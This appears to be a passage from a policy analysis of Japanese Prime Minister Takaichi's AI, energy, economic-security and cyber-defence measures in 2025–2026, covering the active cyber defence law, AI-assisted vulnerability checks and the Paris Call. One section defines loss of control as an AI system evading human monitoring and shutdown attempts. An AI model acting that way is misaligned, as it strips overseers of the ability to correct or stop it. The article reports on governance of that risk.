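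Japan does have a labour shortage. The July slides show that the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about 15 million, or a fifth, in thirty years. They also cite an estimate by Mizuho Research & Technologies that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2 per cent of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers. But automation that fills a vacancy in one company can remove a job in another. Officials assume that people whose work is automated will move to occupations that are still short of staff. For a lorry driver, that might mean retraining as a care worker and earning less. Takaichi's claim is more confident than the AI Basic Plan, in which her government acknowledges concerns about employment and inequality.

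### Electricity for data centres and chip plants

AI needs electricity for data centres and chip factories. The national energy plan of February 2025, which Takaichi inherited from Ishiba, forecasts that Japan will generate 1.1 to 1.2 trillion kilowatt-hours in fiscal 2040, up from about 985 billion in fiscal 2023. Data centres and chip factories are a large part of the reason. The price of electricity matters too. With Japan's price set at 100, Kioxia's own comparison puts Taiwan at 96, the United States at 75 and South Korea at 60.

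Takaichi supports restarting existing reactors, developing new types and building fusion plants. Of these, restarts can help soonest. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the Fukushima disaster of 2011. That brought the number of reactors restarted nationwide since the disaster to 15. The energy plan aims for nuclear power to supply about 20 per cent of electricity in 2040, compared with less than 10 per cent in 2023.

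New reactors are much further away. Kansai Electric began a survey for a possible replacement reactor at its Mihama plant in November 2025, which is only the first step. Takaichi has listed next-generation reactors among the technologies in which Japan leads the world, and she counts fusion among the "seeds of future growth" (author's translation). The fusion figure of 3.1 trillion yen is based on a single demonstration plant, which the government hopes will generate power in the 2030s.

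Sumiko Takeuchi, an energy specialist on the growth council, said next-generation technologies would come into use around 2040 at the earliest, and urged the government to reform nuclear regulation and make faster use of existing reactors. The main weakness in the energy part of the strategy is that the projected spending on data centres comes by fiscal 2035, while new reactors and fusion will contribute little before then. In November Takaichi named power infrastructure as one of four urgent problems and asked ministers for measures that would work quickly.

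Where companies build data centres also affects how soon they can get power. Most of Japan's data centres are near Tokyo and Osaka. The government wants to steer new ones to designated areas and to plan power lines and data cables together, a policy it calls "Watt-Bit Collaboration". Fast optical networks would let companies build a data centre near a power station and still serve users in a distant city. In June Takaichi promised regulatory changes to speed up construction of AI data centres. Endo went further and proposed secure data centres run mainly on nuclear power.

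### The Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States

Takaichi's government signed the Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States on 28 October 2025, a week after she took office. The two governments agreed to support AI policies that favour innovation, protect sensitive technology, and promote exports of American and Japanese AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would work together on measurement and standards. The deal also covers quantum technology, fusion, telecoms and space.

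The memorandum of cooperation has no legal force, and neither side promised a sum of money. Its value depends on what agencies and companies do with it. AISI signed a separate agreement with Anthropic the next day.

Under the 2025 trade agreement, Japan promised to invest 550 billion dollars in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The first projects, announced in February 2026, included a large gas-fired power plant in Ohio to meet demand from data centres. Japan is therefore helping to finance electricity for American AI while Japanese chipmakers are asking for cheaper power.

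### China and the supply of materials

On 7 November 2025, the same day she ordered the review of the Economic Security Promotion Act, Takaichi told a parliamentary committee that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships could threaten Japan's survival. Japanese law allows the country to use force alongside an ally in such a situation. China demanded a retraction. She refused, though she said she would avoid discussing specific scenarios in future.

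China first put pressure on Japan by advising its citizens not to travel there and stopping imports of Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it turned to technology. Its commerce ministry banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's armed forces and to any other buyer who might strengthen them. It also opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking.

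The export ban matters for robots because China dominates the processing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric motors. A broad rule on military use leaves civilian companies unsure whether they will get a licence. Economic security policy is supposed to guard against this kind of pressure, which could hurt the industry Takaichi is betting on most.

Her government has responded by looking for other supplies. The growth strategy projects 6.3 trillion yen for refining and recycling critical minerals, including mines and refineries abroad, and the November draft lists this as one of two priorities under economic security. The government will also continue industrial-scale trials of mining rare-earth mud from the seabed, with research into making it profitable. Permanent magnets have a separate roadmap worth 0.2 trillion yen. New mines and refineries take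 years to build, so none of this removes the near-term risk.

### AI sovereignty and the aim of third place

The second AI Basic Plan calls for "open" AI sovereignty. Japan would divide tasks with friendly countries while gaining more control over computing power, data and models for government, defence and critical infrastructure. It should be able to keep those services running if a foreign supplier cuts it off. The government also wants to make Japan more indispensable through its chipmaking materials, equipment and workplace data.

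The revised national security documents, due by the end of 2026, will set the more ambitious goal of making Japan the leading AI nation after the United States and China, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). An outline that the LDP broadly approved on 25 November calls for less reliance on other countries for AI, heavy investment in self-driving and physical AI, and technology that would make Japan indispensable.

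Japan can aim for third place while using American products, and in doing so it accepts that it will not catch up with the two leaders soon. Reducing dependence while promoting rapid adoption is a harder task for the government. A ministry that can switch between models from two American companies depends less on either company, but just as much on the United States. The same problem arises in physical AI, where developers need huge amounts of training data that are hard to collect in the real world. The Cabinet Office's slides present a platform from the American chipmaker Nvidia as a way to generate these data in simulation.

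Japanese models would make Japan less dependent on foreign AI developers. So would models whose trained weights are public, because a Japanese operator can keep running them even if the developer withdraws support. Both still need advanced processors. The government is funding work towards mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Japan, but a factory does not replace Nvidia's designs or the software that developers have built around them. For now, Japan's supply of processors is protected mostly by American chip companies' need for Japanese materials and equipment. That gives Japan some leverage in a dispute, but it would not keep a hospital's AI system running if an American supplier cut off access.

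## Cyberattacks, loss of control and international cooperation

On 31 July 2026 Takaichi told the government's Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters that Japan could benefit from investment in the 17 growth fields of her investment programme only if it responded more strongly to cyber threats. She said that rapid advances in AI were making those threats worse and that attacks "will not wait for us to prepare" (author's translation), according to the Prime Minister's Office.

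Takaichi's main legal tool against cyberattacks is Japan's active cyber defence law, which the Diet passed on 16 May 2025, when Ishiba was Prime Minister and she had no Cabinet post. The law allows the state to look for signs of an attack in communications data, and to enter and disable the attacker's servers before or during the attack.

### How the active cyber defence law works

Suppose a foreign group has hidden malicious software in the network of a Japanese power company and controls it from a server abroad. The law gives the government these powers:

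1. **Reports from companies.** The power company must tell the government about the intrusion. This duty applies to operators of essential infrastructure, the same companies that the Economic Security Promotion Act covers. A public-private council lets officials share sensitive information about the threat with other companies.
2. **Collecting traffic.** The government can copy communications between Japan and other countries, and foreign communications that pass through Japan, if it cannot otherwise understand the attack. It does not need the consent of the people communicating. Companies can also agree to share their own traffic. The government cannot use the power to collect without consent on communications that begin and end in Japan.
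3. **Filtering.** Software picks out technical data connected with attacks, such as IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network), commands and times. It deletes the rest, and officials may not read the text of an email.
4. **Entering the server.** Police officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency can enter the server under senior command and delete the malicious software or cut its connection. If a foreign attack is exceptionally organised and sophisticated, the Prime Minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act together with the police. For a server abroad, they must consult the foreign minister first.

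The Cyber Communications Information Supervisory Commission, a legally independent body, oversees these operations. The Prime Minister appoints its chair and four members with the Diet's consent. The government needs the commission's approval before collecting traffic without consent or entering a server. In an emergency, the police or the Self-Defense Forces can enter first and inform the commission afterwards.

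The provisions on the public-private council and the powers to enter servers took effect on 1 October 2026. The law gives the government until November 2027 to begin the traffic analysis. Japan can therefore disable attackers' servers before it has the full monitoring system meant to find them. Until that system is running, it depends more on reports from victims, security companies and friendly governments.

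### The privacy objection

Article 21 of Japan's Constitution protects the secrecy of communications. The Japanese Communist Party, which voted against the bill, argued that the state would collect data without a court warrant about people who were not suspected of anything. It also warned that entering a server in another country could violate that country's sovereignty.

The government cited the automatic filter, the exclusion of purely domestic traffic, and criminal penalties for officials who misuse the data. The commission must also report to the Diet every year. During the debate, the lower house added a clause on respecting the secrecy of communications.

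These safeguards protect the content of messages better than records of who contacts whom. A record that one device connected to a newspaper's tip line every night can be revealing even if nobody reads the messages. The filter should remove such a record unless it is related to an attack, so the protection depends heavily on the criteria officials set. The commission is a stronger check than the records inspector under Takaichi's clearance law because it must approve most actions in advance. But it will rely largely on information from the agencies making the requests.

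### Project YATA-Shield

The government drew up Project YATA-Shield in May 2026 in response to advances in AI. When Takaichi mentioned it in July, she referred to the growing sophistication of AI in general and did not name a model.

The concern is that a model good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. A defender can have the model examine a program's code or probe a test copy of a system. The model suggests a weak point, a specialist checks that it is real, and the system's owner repairs it. An attacker can find the flaw the same way and exploit it. Defenders have the advantage of early access to the system and its code, but they lose that advantage if the repair takes months.

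At a meeting in July, Takaichi told ministers to improve security within the government and the way infrastructure operators handle flaws. The meeting also adopted common standards for critical infrastructure and a policy on threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders who are already inside.

Takaichi ordered two kinds of AI-assisted checks to start earlier than planned on 26 October. In the first, highly skilled testers would simulate attacks with the help of advanced AI. Akazawa, the economy minister, would use the staff and expertise of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that supports cybersecurity, for this work. In the second, each minister would have advanced AI look for flaws in their own ministry's systems, drawing on the expertise of AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The second check adds to the workload of AISI, which was already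 short of staff.

Takaichi did not say which models the ministries would use. A ministry that uses a foreign company's model may have to trust that company with a list of unrepaired flaws in government systems, which would be valuable to an attacker.

### The data breaches of autumn 2026

Takaichi gave these orders after a series of cyberattacks on Japanese companies. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) put the number of exposed personal records at 260 million, about twice Japan's population. One victim, the internet group GMO, offered about 150 million yen for information identifying its attackers, according to News On Japan's *GMO Offers 150 Million Yen Reward to Identify Cyberattackers* (2026).

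Many of Takaichi's orders at the first ministerial meeting on the breaches, on 26 October, concerned practical help for victims. Victims were to get the support they needed whether they first contacted the police, the Information-technology Promotion Agency or a local authority. The National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates the government's work, was to create a way for victims to use private experts from the first response through recovery. Ministers were to collect information from companies in every industry they oversee, not only infrastructure operators.

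She also said that once the government had established the facts of an attack, it would choose from all possible responses, including entering and disabling servers. The government had held that power for less than four weeks, and her remarks do not show that it had been used.

The government completed an emergency package on 6 November, within the deadline she had set. It has four parts:

- basic security measures, with the help of AI
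- better collection of information, investigation and analysis
- strategic responses to attacks
- support for victims and measures to limit further harm

That morning the Cabinet had approved about 10 billion yen from reserve funds for immediate needs. Takaichi told the finance minister and others to work on funding the rest.

Her other instructions that day went beyond the existing system. She wanted the National Cybersecurity Office to learn of attacks on essential infrastructure within hours if possible, and the same day at the latest. This target covers the initial report of an attack, since a company may need weeks to find out what the attackers took. Even a short warning could let other operators check for the same intruder.

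She also asked Furukawa, by then responsible for cybersecurity as well as AI policy, to consider amending the 2025 law so that the government could collect more intelligence on attacks. Officials would study how other major countries monitor suspicious traffic to private companies. The National Cybersecurity Office already monitors such traffic to government bodies and some other organizations, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

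| Measure | Status on 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public-private council | In force since 1 October |
| Power to enter and disable attackers' servers | In force since 1 October |
| About 10 billion yen from reserve funds | Approved by the Cabinet |
| AI-assisted checks of government systems | Ordered to start earlier than planned |
| Reports of attacks within hours or on the same day | Target |
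| Monitoring of suspicious traffic to private companies | Under study |
| Amendment of the 2025 law | Under study |

Monitoring traffic to private companies would reopen the argument about privacy. A bank could agree to let the government watch its network, but its customers' communications would also pass through the system. The safeguards in the 2025 law might cover this, depending on what officials propose.

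In her remarks at the two meetings, Takaichi did not attribute any of the breaches to AI. She cited the speed of cyberattacks "in the AI era" (author's translation) as a reason for faster reporting, and otherwise spoke of AI as a tool for defence. Japanese companies do face attacks that use AI, and GMO had surveyed them, as the technology site ASCII reported in *GMO Survey Reveals Reality of AI Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026). That does not show that AI played a part in the breaches that led to the package, though most of the measures would be useful whether or not it did.

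### Loss of control and the Paris Call

On 9 November, three days after the emergency package, Takaichi spoke by video at a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. About 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. She told them that frontier AI offered unprecedented opportunities but had created new security challenges, and she named misuse, such as in cyberattacks, and loss of control. She called international cooperation essential because the effects cross borders, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

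In a cyberattack, a person uses AI as a weapon. In a loss of control, an AI system evades human monitoring and shutdown attempts, and people find it extremely hard to regain control. Takaichi went further by naming loss of control than she had in July, when she presented the second AI Basic Plan and gave misuse in cyberattacks as her only example of a new risk.

She was more cautious about what governments should do. In her summary on X, which ASCII published in full, she said Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe but that there could be "various approaches" (author's translation), including different forms of oversight. She wanted international discussion of how to combine innovation with protection against risks. She also mentioned the review of the AI Promotion Act and offered AISI's expertise for cooperation on risk assessment.

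The meeting produced a declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), with commitments for governments and companies. The signatories agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. The declaration has no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

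Japan appears not to have signed at the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. ASCII reported that Japan had held back. Citing press reports, it added that Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara had said on 10 November that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach.

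However, the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also lists Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone as signatories and gives 9 November as the date they all signed. This is hard to reconcile with Kihara's statement the next day. The declaration was open to new endorsements, so Japan may have joined shortly afterwards, or the Dutch list may be wrong. The Dutch list also omits Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up that the Canadian list includes.

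Kihara's explanation fits the state of Japanese law. Signatories to the Paris Call commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities. Japan has no such binding standards for frontier models and was still reviewing the Act, so signing could have looked like deciding the review's outcome in advance. But the Call is voluntary, and a government that wants international cooperation could have signed it and kept most of its freedom to choose its own rules. The United States and China did not sign.

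No statement by Takaichi on binding limits for frontier AI, or on slowing its development, has come to light.

### The G7 and the Hiroshima AI Process

Takaichi joined other leaders at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026 for a working lunch on the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The office's notice does not include her remarks.

Japan's position is clearer from the follow-up meeting of digital ministers on 20 October, which Akinai (2026) described in *Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety at G7 Digital Ministers' Meeting*. The French chair's statement covered misuse and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, but did not decide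 to create one.

Hisayuki Fujii, the internal affairs minister, offered Japan's help with risk assessment and information sharing. He wanted to keep the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its G7 presidency in 2023, as a common basis for international AI governance. Takaichi made the same case at the French meeting three weeks later.

Under the process, developers can publish reports on how they follow an international code of conduct. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, and 31 in the second in October 2026. By August, 69 countries and the European Union belonged to a group that supports the process. This gives Japan a framework that many governments already accept, so it does not have to negotiate a new institution.

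The reports make it easier to compare safety practices, but because they are voluntary and developers write their own, readers cannot tell from them whether a company has left out a serious problem. Seven Japanese companies took part in each round, so all the growth in participation came from other countries.

The G7 ministers discussed how to manage the most advanced AI. Takaichi's Communist opponents in parliament have instead asked the government to call on other countries to pause or ban its development, according to Akinai.

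### Germany and the planned AI summit

Takaichi met the German Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, in Tokyo on 28 October. After talks of about half an hour, they announced a Japan-Germany AI High-Level Dialogue and issued joint declarations on advanced technology and on economic security. The economic security declaration includes a promise to find more sources of critical minerals and make carmakers less dependent on rare earths, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. The two countries have plenty to discuss because both have large manufacturing industries and depend on foreign suppliers for important parts of their AI systems, but the dialogue is only an agreement to talk.

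Merz also agreed to work with Japan towards an AI summit there, News On Japan reported. Takaichi had ordered the summit in December 2025, and it was meant to bring together officials and researchers from around the world to discuss subjects including AI's risks, according to Jiji Press in *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. In July she told Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, to reach agreement with other countries quickly.

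On 9 November she again promised to hold the summit early but gave no date. Other countries have already claimed 2027 and 2028 in the existing series of AI summits, so Japan will have to wait until 2029 or hold a separate meeting, unless one of those hosts gives up or shares its place.
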